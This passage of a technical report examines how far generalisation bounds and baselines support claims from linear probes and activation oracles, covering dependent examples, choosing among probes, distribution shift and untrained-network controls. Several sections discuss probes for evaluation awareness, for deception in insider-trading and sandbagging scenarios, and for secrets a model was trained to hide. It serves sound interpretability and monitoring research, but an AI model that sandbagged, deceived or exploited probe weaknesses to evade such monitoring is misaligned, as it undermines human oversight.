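If the examples are independent and the expected error never rises with more data, the final probe's expected error rate is at most the average of L²‖ŵ‖²/n. The table of mislabelled statements shows that the second condition can fail when n is close to d.

Norm-based bounds can therefore explain why some linear probes generalise after a perfect fit, but only when the labels align very closely with the strong directions in the activations. In the earlier example, 2,400 statements have 50 strong directions (s² = 1,000) and 2,350 weak ones (s² = 1). If all the vectors have the same length, L²‖ŵ‖²/n is below 0.1 only when more than 99.6% of the labels' squared length lies in the patterns of the 50 strong directions. At 90%, the value is 2.2 and the bound guarantees nothing.

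### Three numbers for the same probe

A researcher could report three different numbers for a linear probe that fits its training labels:

- Its total capacity is the Rademacher complexity of all linear probes on the sample, which is 1 here.
- Its capacity at the norm reached on the real labels is B√(M²/n), where B is the length of the trained probe's weights.
- The norm needed for real labels, compared with the norm needed for random ones, shows how well the activations suit the real labels.

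The last comparison doesn't require any training. The shortest weight vector that fits labels y exactly has a squared length of yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y. For coin-flip labels, the average squared length is the sum of 1/s_j² over the singular values s_j of H, because the cross terms cancel as before.

Consider four statements with four activations each:

| Statement | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 | Activation 4 |
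|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | −10 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| D | −10 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

If A and B are true and C and D are false, the labels follow activation 1, and a weight of 0.1 on it fits them exactly. If A and C are true and B and D are false, the labels follow activation 2, which needs a weight of 1. Coin-flip labels need a weight vector with a typical length of 0.87. The table also includes a case where activation 4 is 100 for every statement, like a massive activation.

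| Case | Total capacity | Capacity bound at the real norm | Norm for real labels | Norm for random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels follow activation 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.1 | 0.87 |
| Labels follow activation 2 | 1 | 5.07 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Labels follow activation 1, activation 4 is 100 | 1 | 5.03 | 0.1 | 0.71 |

Total capacity is the same in all three cases. The capacity bound at the real norm is nearly identical in the last two, although the labels suit the activations well in only one of them. The large constant activation raised M² without making the labels harder to fit. Only the comparison of norms separates the last two cases, so it is the most informative of the three numbers. In the first case, Liang and Recht's bound is 1.03 mistakes, and the probe makes one, on the first statement, when it has no training data.

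For larger models, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a complexity measure that depends on the labels, and reports very different values for true and random labels on two image datasets. In the model studied by *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (2021), a finite norm is enough to fit any number of noiseless examples, but with noisy labels the norm grows in proportion to the number of examples.

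A high norm doesn't prove that a probe will fail. When the labels follow activation 2, the minimum-norm probe has a higher norm than it does for random labels. But it puts all its weight on activation 2, so it will label all new statements correctly if that activation also tracks truth in them. *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (2018) reports that randomising 1% of the labels made the norm more than ten times larger but barely reduced accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, better input features raised the norm from 220 to 390 while halving the error.

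The comparison also depends on how the researcher scales the activations. If activation 1 is divided by 10, as standardising would do, every labelling of the four statements requires weights of length exactly 1, so real and random labels no longer differ in the weight length they require.

A low norm shows that the property is prominent in the activations, but not that the network learned it. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two hidden quantities through a wide network with random, untrained weights. Linear probes recovered both quantities almost perfectly, and the quantities accounted for about 70% of the variation along the network's strongest direction.

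The norm also doesn't show which property the probe has found. If the two false statements in the first case happen to be the only ones that contain the word "not", the labels for truth are the same as the labels for the absence of "not", so all three numbers are the same for both properties.

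## What goes wrong when examples are related or the probe is chosen after seeing results?

The generalisation bounds in the earlier sections assume that training examples are independent draws from one source and the researcher fixed the probe class before seeing results. Probing studies often break both assumptions. Many also use a probe on text from a new source, which the bounds don't cover.

### Related examples on both sides of the split

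Words from one text share a topic and an author, and in a decoder-only model each word's vector also depends on all the words before it. Statements from one template, such as "The city of Oslo is in Norway", share most of their wording. Many truth datasets pair each statement with its negation, so the label of one determines the label of the other.

The LessWrong forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* shows how such relations can distort even a held-out score. The XOR ("exclusive or") of two features is true when exactly one of them is present. The post reports that linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read XORs that the model had no obvious reason to compute. One was whether a statement began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. The data were 1,500 statements about where cities are and 1,500 negated ones. The probes were trained on 80% of them,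 which are the 2,400 statements in 5,120 dimensions from the earlier example.

For comparison, the researcher scrambled the network's weights and trained new probes on its activations. These activations contained almost no information about truth, yet a probe trained to detect it scored below 50% on held-out statements. A commenter objected that on large, independent samples such a probe should learn to predict the more common label.

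Their explanation was that the training and test sets were not independent. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If more of the true ones are in the training set, more of the false ones are in the test set. A probe that has learned to call statements about India true will then do worse than chance. If eight statements are in the training set and two in the test set, the two test statements have the same label with probability 4/9, in which case the probe gets both wrong. Otherwise it gets one right, so its average accuracy is 28%.

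Negations can have a larger effect if the split separates them from their partners. Suppose a probe gives each test statement its partner's label if the partner was in the training set, and otherwise guesses. In a random 80/20 split, about four in five test statements have a partner in training, so the probe mislabels those and scores about 10%. If the partners were paraphrases with the same label, it would score about 90%, although it has learned nothing general about truth in either case.

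This flaw probably doesn't explain the XOR result. A statement and its negation began with the same name, so their XOR labels were also opposite. Copying a partner's label would therefore have lowered the score, yet the probes were nearly perfect. On the scrambled network, the probes scored no higher than 75%, which a linear probe can reach by computing just "or". But another commenter, who trained on 100,000 product reviews with a different model, also got no more than 75%, so the finding may not hold for every model and dataset.

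One suggested remedy was to draw both the training and test sets with replacement from the full dataset. This removes the negative relation between them, but it lets the same statement appear in both. With 500 training draws from 1,500 statements, about 28% of test draws repeat a training statement. A probe that memorised its training statements and guessed on the rest would score about 64%.

Keeping each group of related examples on one side of the split is safer. *Before the Choice*, which uses small symbolic puzzles to look for traces of the options a model did not choose, made 16 related variants of each puzzle and kept each family entirely within the training, validation or test data.

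### Counting the independent examples

Splitting by group removes the leak, but related examples still carry less evidence than independent ones, and the symmetrisation proof doesn't hold for them.

Usunier, Amini and Gallinari (2005), in *Generalization error bounds for classifiers trained with interdependent data*, repair the proof with a graph. They join every two examples that may depend on each other, then colour the examples so that no joined pair shares a colour. Examples of one colour are independent, so the usual proof works within each colour, and a weighted sum combines the results. If χ is the number of colours needed, the complexity bound for linear probes with weights of length at most B becomes

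B √(χM²/n),

where M² is again the mean squared length of the vectors. The term for an unrepresentative sample also grows by √χ, so n examples count as only n/χ. (Strictly, χ is a fractional version of the number of colours, which can be slightly smaller.) Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, point out that χ is at most one more than the largest number of examples joined to any single example, which is easy to count.

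In an earlier example, a margin bound guaranteed 79% accuracy for a probe trained on 100,000 words. Suppose those words came from 4,000 unrelated texts, 25 from each. The graph needs 25 colours, so the 100,000 words count as 4,000. The complexity term rises from 0.18 to 0.9 and the last term from 0.004 to 0.02, so the guaranteed accuracy falls to about 5%.

Measuring the random-label fit in the usual way would not reveal this problem, because the coin flips are independent even when the words are not. The bound should use the average complexity over samples of 4,000 words, one from each text, which a researcher can measure by training on such samples. A linear probe on 5,120-dimensional vectors can fit any labels on 4,000 words if their vectors are in general position, so this complexity is 1, even though the probe can't fit every labeling of all 100,000 words.

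Examples from one long text are usually less related the farther apart they are. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, therefore cut the sequence into blocks of a examples and use every other block, leaving the blocks between them as gaps. *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition* (2019) describes this as "thinning" the sample. A sequence of m examples then counts as μ = m/(2a), so 100,000 consecutive words in blocks of 100 count as 500.

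The method adds 2(μ − 1)β(*a*) to the probability that the bound fails, where μ is the number of blocks and β(*a*) measures how much the past can still affect events more than *a* steps later. With 500 blocks, β(100) would have to be below 0.00005 to keep the added probability under 0.05. Zhang and Amini note that such quantities are usually hard to estimate. The assumption that dependence fades with distance is even more doubtful for a transformer, because attention can carry information from the first word of a text to any later position.

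These bounds allow for the worst case, in which all the words from one text are effectively copies. For the held-out accuracy of a finished probe, a standard formula from survey statistics takes account of weaker relations. If each text supplies m test words and the correlation between the probe's errors within a text is ρ, then n words count as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The next table applies it to 10,000 test words, with 25 from each text.

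| Correlation of errors within a text | Effective number of words | Standard error of a 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.3 points |
| 0.1 | 2,941 | 0.6 points |
| 0.5 | 769 | 1.1 points |
| 1 | 400 | 1.5 points |

A researcher can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole texts when calculating a confidence interval. *Before the Choice* resampled whole families in this way for its main test.

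Relations between examples can also change the success rate expected by chance. In a later experiment, the same study used pairs of puzzles with opposite correct answers and at first counted a pair as a success only if the probe got both right. Two independent guesses would succeed 25% of the time. But a probe that always gives opposite answers gets either both right or both wrong, so it succeeds 50% of the time by guessing. In simulations of such a probe, the test gave a false positive every time. The study then switched to scoring single puzzles against 50% and estimated what chance would produce by randomly reversing the sign of each family's average result. The false-positive rate fell to 2.2%, against an intended 2.5%.

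### Choosing the best of many probes

A researcher who trains a probe on each of 40 layers and reports the best has searched all 40 probe classes, so the bound has to cover their union. For probes that return +1 or −1, the complexity of the union exceeds that of the most flexible single class by at most √(2 ln 40 / n), which is 0.055 for 2,400 statements. This follows from the same concentration argument that shows a few sets of coin flips are enough to measure a random-label fit.

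The choice also affects held-out accuracy if the researcher picks the winner and reports its score on the same statements. A union bound gives the cost. For all 40 guarantees to hold together with 95% confidence, each may fail with probability of only 0.05/40. The allowance for an unlucky test set of n statements therefore grows from √(ln(1/0.05) / 2n) to √(ln(40/0.05) / 2n). With 600 test statements, the allowances are:

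| What the researcher chose among | Number of probes | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 5.0 points |
| 40 layers | 40 | 7.5 points |
| 40 layers and 5 token positions | 200 | 8.3 points |
| The same, with 100 penalties each | 20,000 | 10.4 points |

The correction for trying several probes grows only with the logarithm of their number, so it stays manageable even when every probe tried is counted. Omitting it is riskier. If 40 unrelated probes have nothing to find, each has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, and the chance that at least one passes is 87%. The best of the 40 would have an average accuracy of about 54.4% on 600 balanced statements and about 61% on 100.

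Probes on neighbouring layers usually make similar errors, so the union bound charges too much. A permutation test that repeats the whole selection takes this similarity into account:

1. Run the full search on the real labels and record the winner's held-out score.
2. Shuffle the labels in a way that preserves the relations between examples. For a statement and its negation, for instance, toss a coin to decide whether they exchange labels.
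3. Repeat the full search on the shuffled labels, including the choice of layer, token position and penalty, and record the new winner's score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. If k of 199 shuffled searches do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/200.

An ordinary shuffled-label control, which retrains only the winning probe, sets too low a bar because it leaves out the search.

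*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applied this idea to research on evaluation awareness, in which researchers examine whether a model's activations reveal that it recognises a test. They often use a simple linear probe, in which they take the average activation on prompts that announce a test, subtract the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use, and score new examples along the resulting direction. They measure success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Chance is 0.5, and the reported statistic is the largest distance from 0.5 at any layer.

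That statistic is above zero even for a meaningless direction, because it ignores the sign and takes the highest value across layers. To measure how far above, Noël took 204 question pairs published by Manek, randomly reversed the sign of each pair's difference, and recomputed the statistic. The resulting directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values. For Qwen2.5-7B, the largest of the four models, the published score was 0.190, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on how the prompts were formatted. The published score is therefore no evidence that this probe found evaluation awareness, although the model may still represent it.

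Neither the union bound nor the permutation test can account for choices that the researcher didn't record. Noël reports an example from the same project. An early analysis required 75% agreement on one measure and got 70%. After seeing the results, Noël chose a new rule that used only the clearest cases and required 90%, which reversed the verdict on the same data. Noël eventually based the conclusion on a different measure with its original threshold.

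Holding back a test set until the probe is final removes the bias from choosing among probes. *Before the Choice* compared 136 combinations of layer, rank and penalty on development data, selected the best one, and evaluated it once on the test set. The probe got 2.0% of the puzzle pairs right, against 19.5% for a baseline that used only features of the text and the model's answer. The test result needed no correction for the number of combinations tried, because test scores played no part in the selection.

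Selection can also hide information, as the study's later experiments show. The study chose a layer by how well probes read the unchosen option, but those scores were near chance, so the choice mostly reflected noise. On a control question about the chosen path, the probe at that layer scored 0.399, while another layer reached 0.752. This control is the sensitivity test from the previous section, whose score nearly doubled as the training set grew. Failing to find the unchosen option with the smaller samples would therefore have been weak evidence about the model.

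The remedy was to choose the layer by its score on the control question, using 100 new families, and then evaluate the probe on 200 others. With 700 training families, the control score reached 0.886, within 0.023 of the score on the selection families. The probe still decoded the unchosen option no better than chance when the design blocked a known shortcut. That result is now somewhat more credible, though it applies to one kind of probe on one model.

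### When the new text comes from another source

A generalisation bound covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. A probe that is 97% accurate on one source can be 0% accurate on another if the second contains only inputs that the probe gets wrong. If the probability of any event differs by at most t between the two sources, the probe's error can rise by as much as t. Two templates with no statements in common have t = 1, so the bound gives no guarantee when a probe trained on one is used on the other.

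In the cities example, a statement without "not" is true exactly when it names the correct country. A probe trained only on such statements can use either property, but the two give opposite answers on negated statements. Suppose the network has a separate direction for each property. If the two directions are equally strong, the minimum-norm probe gives them equal weight, and on negated statements they cancel, so the probe does no better than chance. If the direction for truth is twice as strong, it contributes four times as much to the score. The probe then stays correct on negated statements, but with 60% of the margin it had on the training statements. In the LessWrong post, probes for truth transferred well from statements beginning with "Alice:" to those beginning with "Bob:", but less well from plain statements to negated ones.

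Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, measured a larger shift. They trained a linear probe to detect deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's role-playing answers, then tested it on two insider-trading scenarios and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly. For comparison, they also trained probes on each new dataset, using only the 100 directions in which the role-playing activations varied most.

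| Test data | AUROC, trained on role-playing | AUROC, trained on the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

A linear probe could therefore separate honest from deceptive answers in all three datasets, but the direction found by training on role-playing transferred poorly.

Reducing the probe's capacity was not enough to fix this. Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each of the 100 directions and judge which would apply beyond role-playing. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated directions scored 0.881 on the insider-trading reports and 0.662 on sandbagging. A probe restricted to the 19 directions with the most variance did much worse on both. Both probes have 19 dimensions and the same rank bound, so that measure of capacity can't explain the difference. The remedy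 is only partial, since the sandbagging score stayed far below 0.869. The experiment also covers only one model and one training dataset.

Changing the wording of a task's introduction can change the resulting direction even when the task itself stays the same. Noël wrote six introductions that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs with identical task text. Two directions built from the same pair of introductions, but from separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37.

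The choice of introductions could also reverse a conclusion about models. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and probe score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two published studies reported correlations of opposite sign, and both values fall within this range. Four models is a small sample for a correlation, but Noël also found both signs in two other model families.

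More tasks would have helped little, because tasks that share introductions behave like words from one text. A single task was enough to recover the direction for a pair of introductions almost exactly. Noël estimated how reliably the scores rank the four models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one pair of introductions, reliability was 0.018, and unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.021. Unlimited pairs would raise it to 0.541.

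When a claim extends beyond one wording, the researcher should therefore count prompts or templates, not individual statements. If the claim is that a probe detects truth in statements generally, 2,400 statements from one template count as one example. Testing that claim requires many templates, with some held out entirely, and a separate score for each. A bound could then apply to new templates from the same source, with n equal to the number of templates. For a change as large as moving from role-playing to sandbagging, the researcher needs labelled examples of sandbagging to test the probe on.

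## Can low capacity and high accuracy together show that the model represents the property?

Suppose a researcher avoids every problem described so far. They tag 100,000 independent words, choose a linear probe in advance and measure a random-label fit of 0.1. The probe then tags 97% of new words correctly. The researcher might reason as follows:

1. The probe class can barely fit arbitrary labels.
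2. The probe therefore didn't reach 97% by memorising.
3. The pattern it found must therefore have been in the activations.
4. The network therefore represents parts of speech.

The first three steps are sound, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. The pattern may be in the activations because the network computed which words are nouns, or because it passed along features of the text that make nouns easy to identify.

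The generalisation bound doesn't show which of these happened. It relates two error rates of one combined system, the network followed by the probe. The proof only needs independent pairs of a vector and a label, so it holds whether the vectors come from a trained network, an untrained one or a table of letter counts. Testing on held-out words also gives a more precise estimate of the error rate than the bound does. To credit the network with the 97%, the researcher has to know how well the probe would have done without the network's processing.

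### A probe class with one function

Suppose a probe class contains only one function, which reconstructs the text from h and then runs a part-of-speech tagger already trained on other sentences. (This counterexample and the next are this report's own.) Because the class offers no choice of function, its Rademacher complexity is 0, the lowest possible value. The bound then guarantees that the probe's true error is at most 0.004 above its error on the 100,000 words. Yet the tagger does all the grammatical analysis, and the probe would be just as accurate on any network from which the function can recover the text.

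This probe would also score well on several other measures. It always gives real tags, so its accuracy on a control task would be near chance and its selectivity far above the 26.0 of Hewitt and Liang's linear probe. It would fit random rules no better than a simple baseline, so its restrictiveness would be about 1. In Voita and Titov's variational code, its weights would add nothing to the code length, because the sender and receiver can agree on them in advance.

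Rademacher complexity counts only the choices a researcher makes with the current sample, so it leaves out the choices that produced the tagger, which were made earlier on other data.

We therefore can't infer what a class's members can compute from how many labellings the class can fit. In the earlier example of two yes-or-no features with four combinations, linear probes fit 14 of the 16 possible labellings and have a complexity of 15/16, or about 0.94. A class that contains only the rule "exactly one feature is present" has a complexity of 0, but that rule is a computation no linear probe can perform. A class of probes that store every training vector with its label has a complexity of 1 on distinct vectors, even though these probes only look up labels.

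A small trainable layer on top of a large frozen network has almost as little capacity as a single fixed function. If the frozen part turns h into 50 numbers and training adjusts only a linear layer on them, the rank bound for 100,000 words is about 0.02, no matter how much the frozen part computes.

### Language models as probes

Researchers now use language models to decode activations in much this way. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of a language model to answer questions about the original model's activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's second layer, its vector u at each placeholder becomes

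u + ‖u‖ × h/‖h‖,

where h is an activation vector from the model under study. The team trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds of task, then applied them to new questions and to altered versions of the original model.

In their tests on models trained to keep a secret, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of each question and kept the one that did better on validation data. An oracle used this way to probe for a yes-or-no property is a class of only two functions, one for each version of the question, so by Massart's lemma its complexity on 1,000 examples is at most about 0.04. Yet each function is a whole language model that has its own knowledge and can reason about any text it can reconstruct.

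Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether two earlier methods of this kind depended on the activations at all. One task was to name a country's currency, and five others were similar. They compared three ways for Llama 3.1 8B to answer:

- A version trained to read activations received all the activations from one layer.
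- The ordinary model received the input text and the question.
- The ordinary model received the question and a reconstruction of the text, which another model had produced from the activations.

All three methods averaged 0.64 across the six tasks. The third is close to the single-function counterexample, since it recovers the text and then solves the task from it. Its success means that scores on these tasks can't show whether the trained version works the same way.

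In a second experiment, Li and colleagues taught the decoder facts about invented people. The decoder's average accuracy on questions about these facts was 0.24 when the model under study had also learned them and 0.27 when it had not. Both accuracies are low, and guessing may account for much of them because each question had at most ten possible answers. Still, the results give no sign that the decoder was reading the knowledge of the model under study.

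Karvonen and colleagues found better evidence for their oracles with a similar test. They taught the model under study, but not the oracle, facts about 100 invented people. The model then received only a name, and the oracle had to state facts such as the person's favourite food. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, compared with 5% for an untrained oracle, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. In another test, a model had learned to hint at a secret word but never say it. The oracle identified the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

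Neither the prompt nor the oracle's training contained these facts, so any success beyond guessing must have come from the activations. That conclusion depends on where the facts were available, so it would be just as strong if the oracle had high Rademacher complexity.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to build this safeguard into training in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). They wrote questions about how a model's reasoning would continue, which were meant to be hard to answer from the text so far. They also compared the original oracle with a language model that read the full text, on the task of explaining why the model under study was about to change its line of reasoning. The oracle scored 2.10 out of 5, above this baseline, when it received activations from the last 50 tokens, and 1.26 when it received only those from the last token.

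More computing power does not always help. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles further on narrow tasks, the oracles never outperformed simple linear probes. An oracle's failure is also weak evidence that the information is missing, since the activations may contain a concept that the oracle cannot put into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) makes this distinction.

### The same linear probe on word features

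The second counterexample uses a simple probe. Suppose that in a collection of sentences, "love" is a verb exactly when the word before it is "they". One network copies the previous word forward, so one of its activations is 1 after "they" and 0 otherwise. Another network analyses the sentence to determine whether "love" is a verb, and sets the same activation to 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. If their other activations are also the same, the two networks produce the same matrix H on these sentences.

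A probe's accuracy, Rademacher complexity, margin, weight norm and description length all depend only on H, the labels and the training procedure, so they must be the same for both networks. Only sentences that separate the two explanations, such as "we love music", could reveal the difference.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) found a less extreme version of this in published work. It replaced language models' activations with static word vectors, which are the same in every context, and used the same kinds of linear decoder as the original studies. In one of those studies, Gurnee and Tegmark had decoded the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from Llama-2, and described the results as evidence for the ingredients of a world model.

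On Gurnee and Tegmark's data, averages of static word vectors explained 50% to 59% of the variance in coordinates and 42% to 57% of the variance in year of death. Static vectors also separated descriptions of pain from matched control sentences, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. They did about as well at identifying twelve emotions in stories whose writer was told not to name them.

Language models still had an advantage. In Gurnee and Tegmark's results, Llama-2 accounted for 88% to 91% of the variance. Barenholtz found that most of the advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Much of the rest came from identifying which person or place a name referred to. Static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles matched Llama-2-7B on year of death and the smaller Pythia-2.8B on coordinates.

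Static word vectors could reasonably be said to represent geography too, since they are learned from billions of words of text about places. But in that sense of "represent", the probe result would be evidence that geography shapes which words occur together, not that a language model builds a map as it processes a name.

### What low capacity does establish

A low-capacity probe with a high training score rules out the possibility that the labels are unrelated to the activations. Changing one coin flip changes the best agreement in the class by at most 2/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, the probability that the class fits coin flips with an agreement of at least R̂ + t is therefore at most

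exp(−nt²/2).

Suppose R̂ is 0.1 on 100 training words and the probe gets 97 of them right, which is an agreement of 0.94. Then t is 0.84, and the probability is below 10⁻¹⁵. The researcher can conclude without held-out data that tags and activations are related, but few people would doubt that.

Measuring capacity is more useful when comparing representations. If a probe fits random labels equally well on a layer's activations and on simple text features, a greater ability to memorise can't explain higher accuracy on the activations.

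The comparison with static vectors needs this kind of care because those vectors have 300 dimensions and Llama-2-7B's have 4,096. With roughly 30,000 training places, the rank bounds are 0.10 and 0.37, respectively. Barenholtz therefore also compared the representations after reducing each to 300 dimensions.

Equal capacity makes a comparison fairer, but the choice of baseline representation determines what the comparison can show.

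### Untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. It proposes checking interpretability methods in a similar way, by applying them to networks with random weights. The p-value uses the same formula as a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled labels.

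The paper reports three tests with 100 random networks each. In the first, linear probes used the average of BERT's vectors over a sentence to predict whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. Even random vectors give each word its own direction, so their average is a rough record of which words occur, and words like "awful" are good evidence of sentiment.

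The probes in that test had high capacity. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, and each probe trained on 900 sentences, so it could have fitted almost any labels. The second test, on parts of speech, used the words of 500 sentences, which gave it many more examples per dimension. Only the middle layers did significantly better than random networks. The paper cautions that the other layers may still contain the information, since the input word vectors already provide much of it.

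In the third test, the researchers kept the input vectors of a small model, Pythia-160m, and randomised the layers after them. Linear probes explained about 45% of the variance in places' coordinates at the input and about 38% after the random layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations higher than probes on the random ones, although the paper describes the improvement as slight.

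The gap between 45% and 38% matters for choosing a baseline, since a probe could score higher on a trained layer than on a random one just because the trained layer loses less of the information in the input vectors. To show that the network has made the property easier to decode, the probe also has to score higher on the trained layer than on the input vectors.

### Biased test sets

The test data can also inflate a baseline's accuracy. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets used to probe for grammar and meaning. By their count, a probe could tag 98% of the test words in one part-of-speech dataset by recalling the label the same word had in training.

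They removed such items from the test sets and compared trained BERT with a randomly initialised version. The table gives linear probe accuracy. The figures for the full test sets were calculated from the reported relative drops.

| Task | Answerable by recall | Full test set, trained / random | Remaining items, trained / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (OntoNotes) | 98% | 96.5 / 62.1 | 81.6 / 17.4 |
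| Type of grammatical relation (Penn Treebank) | 62% | 86.6 / 52.6 | 78.6 / 33.6 |
| Whether two words are related (Penn Treebank) | 68% | 68.9 / 66.3 | 64.5 / 63.1 |
| Relation between two nouns (SemEval) | 3% | 56.2 / 22.6 | 55.1 / 22.4 |

For parts of speech, the gap between trained and random networks grew from 34 points to 64. The probes on random vectors had relied heavily on recall, which made the random network look better than it was. But only about 4,100 of the 212,000 test words remained, and they are unusual, so 64 points isn't an estimate of the gap for ordinary text.

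In the third row, a linear probe showed almost no difference between the trained and random networks. An MLP on the same remaining items scored 86.7% with the trained network and 80.1% with the random one, which is clearer evidence of what training had added. A more flexible probe can therefore be the better choice, provided the baseline uses the same probe.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra also suggest that description length may be unnecessary for large datasets. They cite an approximation in which description length is the code length of the labels plus (p/2) log n, where p is the number of probe weights and n is the number of examples, and point out that the second term is the same for every representation. But the code length of the labels still varies between representations, so total description length does too. Their argument supports a weaker conclusion, that description length and final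 training loss will rank representations of equal width similarly when n is large.

### Labels that coincide with something else

Using a simple probe or comparing against a random network doesn't help if the labels coincide with an irrelevant difference that the network makes easy to read. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which they treated as examples of deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. A linear probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from its own benchmark, so the probe could have achieved this by identifying the benchmark instead.

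With 5,120 activations and 750 questions, this probe could have fitted any set of labels. A hundred times as many questions from the same benchmarks would lower the rank bound to about 0.26, but the data still wouldn't distinguish the two explanations.

Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the part of the activations that was predictable from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that format explained all of the separation.

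The fall to chance doesn't support that conclusion, because it would have happened in almost any network. Removing the benchmark's effect means subtracting each benchmark's average vector, which leaves the three types of reasoning with the same average. At zero weights, the slope of a logistic probe's training loss depends only on differences between those averages. Once the averages are equal, zero weights are optimal and the probe can only guess. The result would be the same even if the model represented reasoning types perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove a real signal.

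Another control looks faulty. A classifier given only the number of options reportedly scored 33.3%. But only the abductive questions had two options, so it should classify all of those correctly and half of the others, for 67% overall.

The design of their study establishes that when a label and a source coincide, no analysis of the activations for those questions can separate the two. The remedy is to collect questions of all three types in one format, or to test the probe on different types of question within one benchmark.

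### When the baseline is an estimate

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) attempted a more careful correction for a similar problem. Some researchers test whether a benchmark was in a model's training data by checking whether a linear probe on the model's activations can separate the suspect questions from questions the model wasn't trained on. But the two sets often differ in date, topic or style, and classifiers given only the text can separate several widely used pairs.

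Braun measured how probe accuracy changed from layer to layer, then subtracted the change for baseline pairs of text sets, which had a similar surface difference but no difference in exposure. This correction was necessary because accuracy varied across layers even for the baseline pairs, by up to 29.1 percentage points in six tests on real models, and it varied more when the texts differed more.

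The correction also introduced error. When Braun repeated the estimate with different random splits, the results had a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation test used to judge significance. If the two errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is 1.6 to 1.9 times what the test assumed. When Braun included this uncertainty, the p-value of the only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

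None of the tests found evidence of exposure, even on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the benchmark. The negative results are therefore weak evidence that models with unknown training data were not exposed. A researcher who subtracts a baseline should re-estimate it when calculating the uncertainty, just as a permutation test should repeat the search for the best layer.

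### Which networks does a probe result rule out?

Rademacher complexity can also be used to study the model instead of the probe. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*) uses it to define when an explanation of a prediction provides new information. The definition starts with the class of all functions the model might be and keeps those that give the observed prediction. An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one of the remaining functions, and informative if it lowers their Rademacher complexity.

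For example, if the model is known to be linear, its slope and prediction at one point leave only one possible function, so the complexity falls to 0. If the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, the slope at one point is non-trivial but uninformative, because any function in the class can be altered very close to that point to have the right slope without changing its values on the rest of the sample.

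This application to probes is the report's own. Suppose there are four inputs, two nouns and two verbs, and a layer with two activations that are each +1 or −1. If the layer gives each input a different pair of activations, there are 24 possible assignments. A researcher doesn't know which assignment the network uses, but finds that a probe classifies all four inputs correctly.

| Probe that succeeds | Possible layers that remain | Complexity of the possible first activations |
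|---|---|---|
| Any function of both activations | 24 | 0.625 |
| Linear probe on both activations | 16 | 0.625 |
| Sign of the first activation, either way round | 8 | 0.375 |

The first probe would have succeeded on every layer, so its success is trivial. This is a small example of the lossless-encoding argument. A linear probe's success rules out the eight layers in which no straight boundary separates nouns from verbs. That success is non-trivial, but it is uninformative about the first activation, which could still follow any of the same six patterns. The third probe leaves only two patterns, and the complexity falls.

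In this example, a probe's success is more informative when fewer of the possible layers would have allowed it. Restricting the probe therefore has a use that the generalisation bound doesn't describe. This is also why untrained networks are a useful baseline. They are a sample of the networks the researcher wants to rule out, so if the probe succeeds on most of them, its success on the trained network rules out very little.

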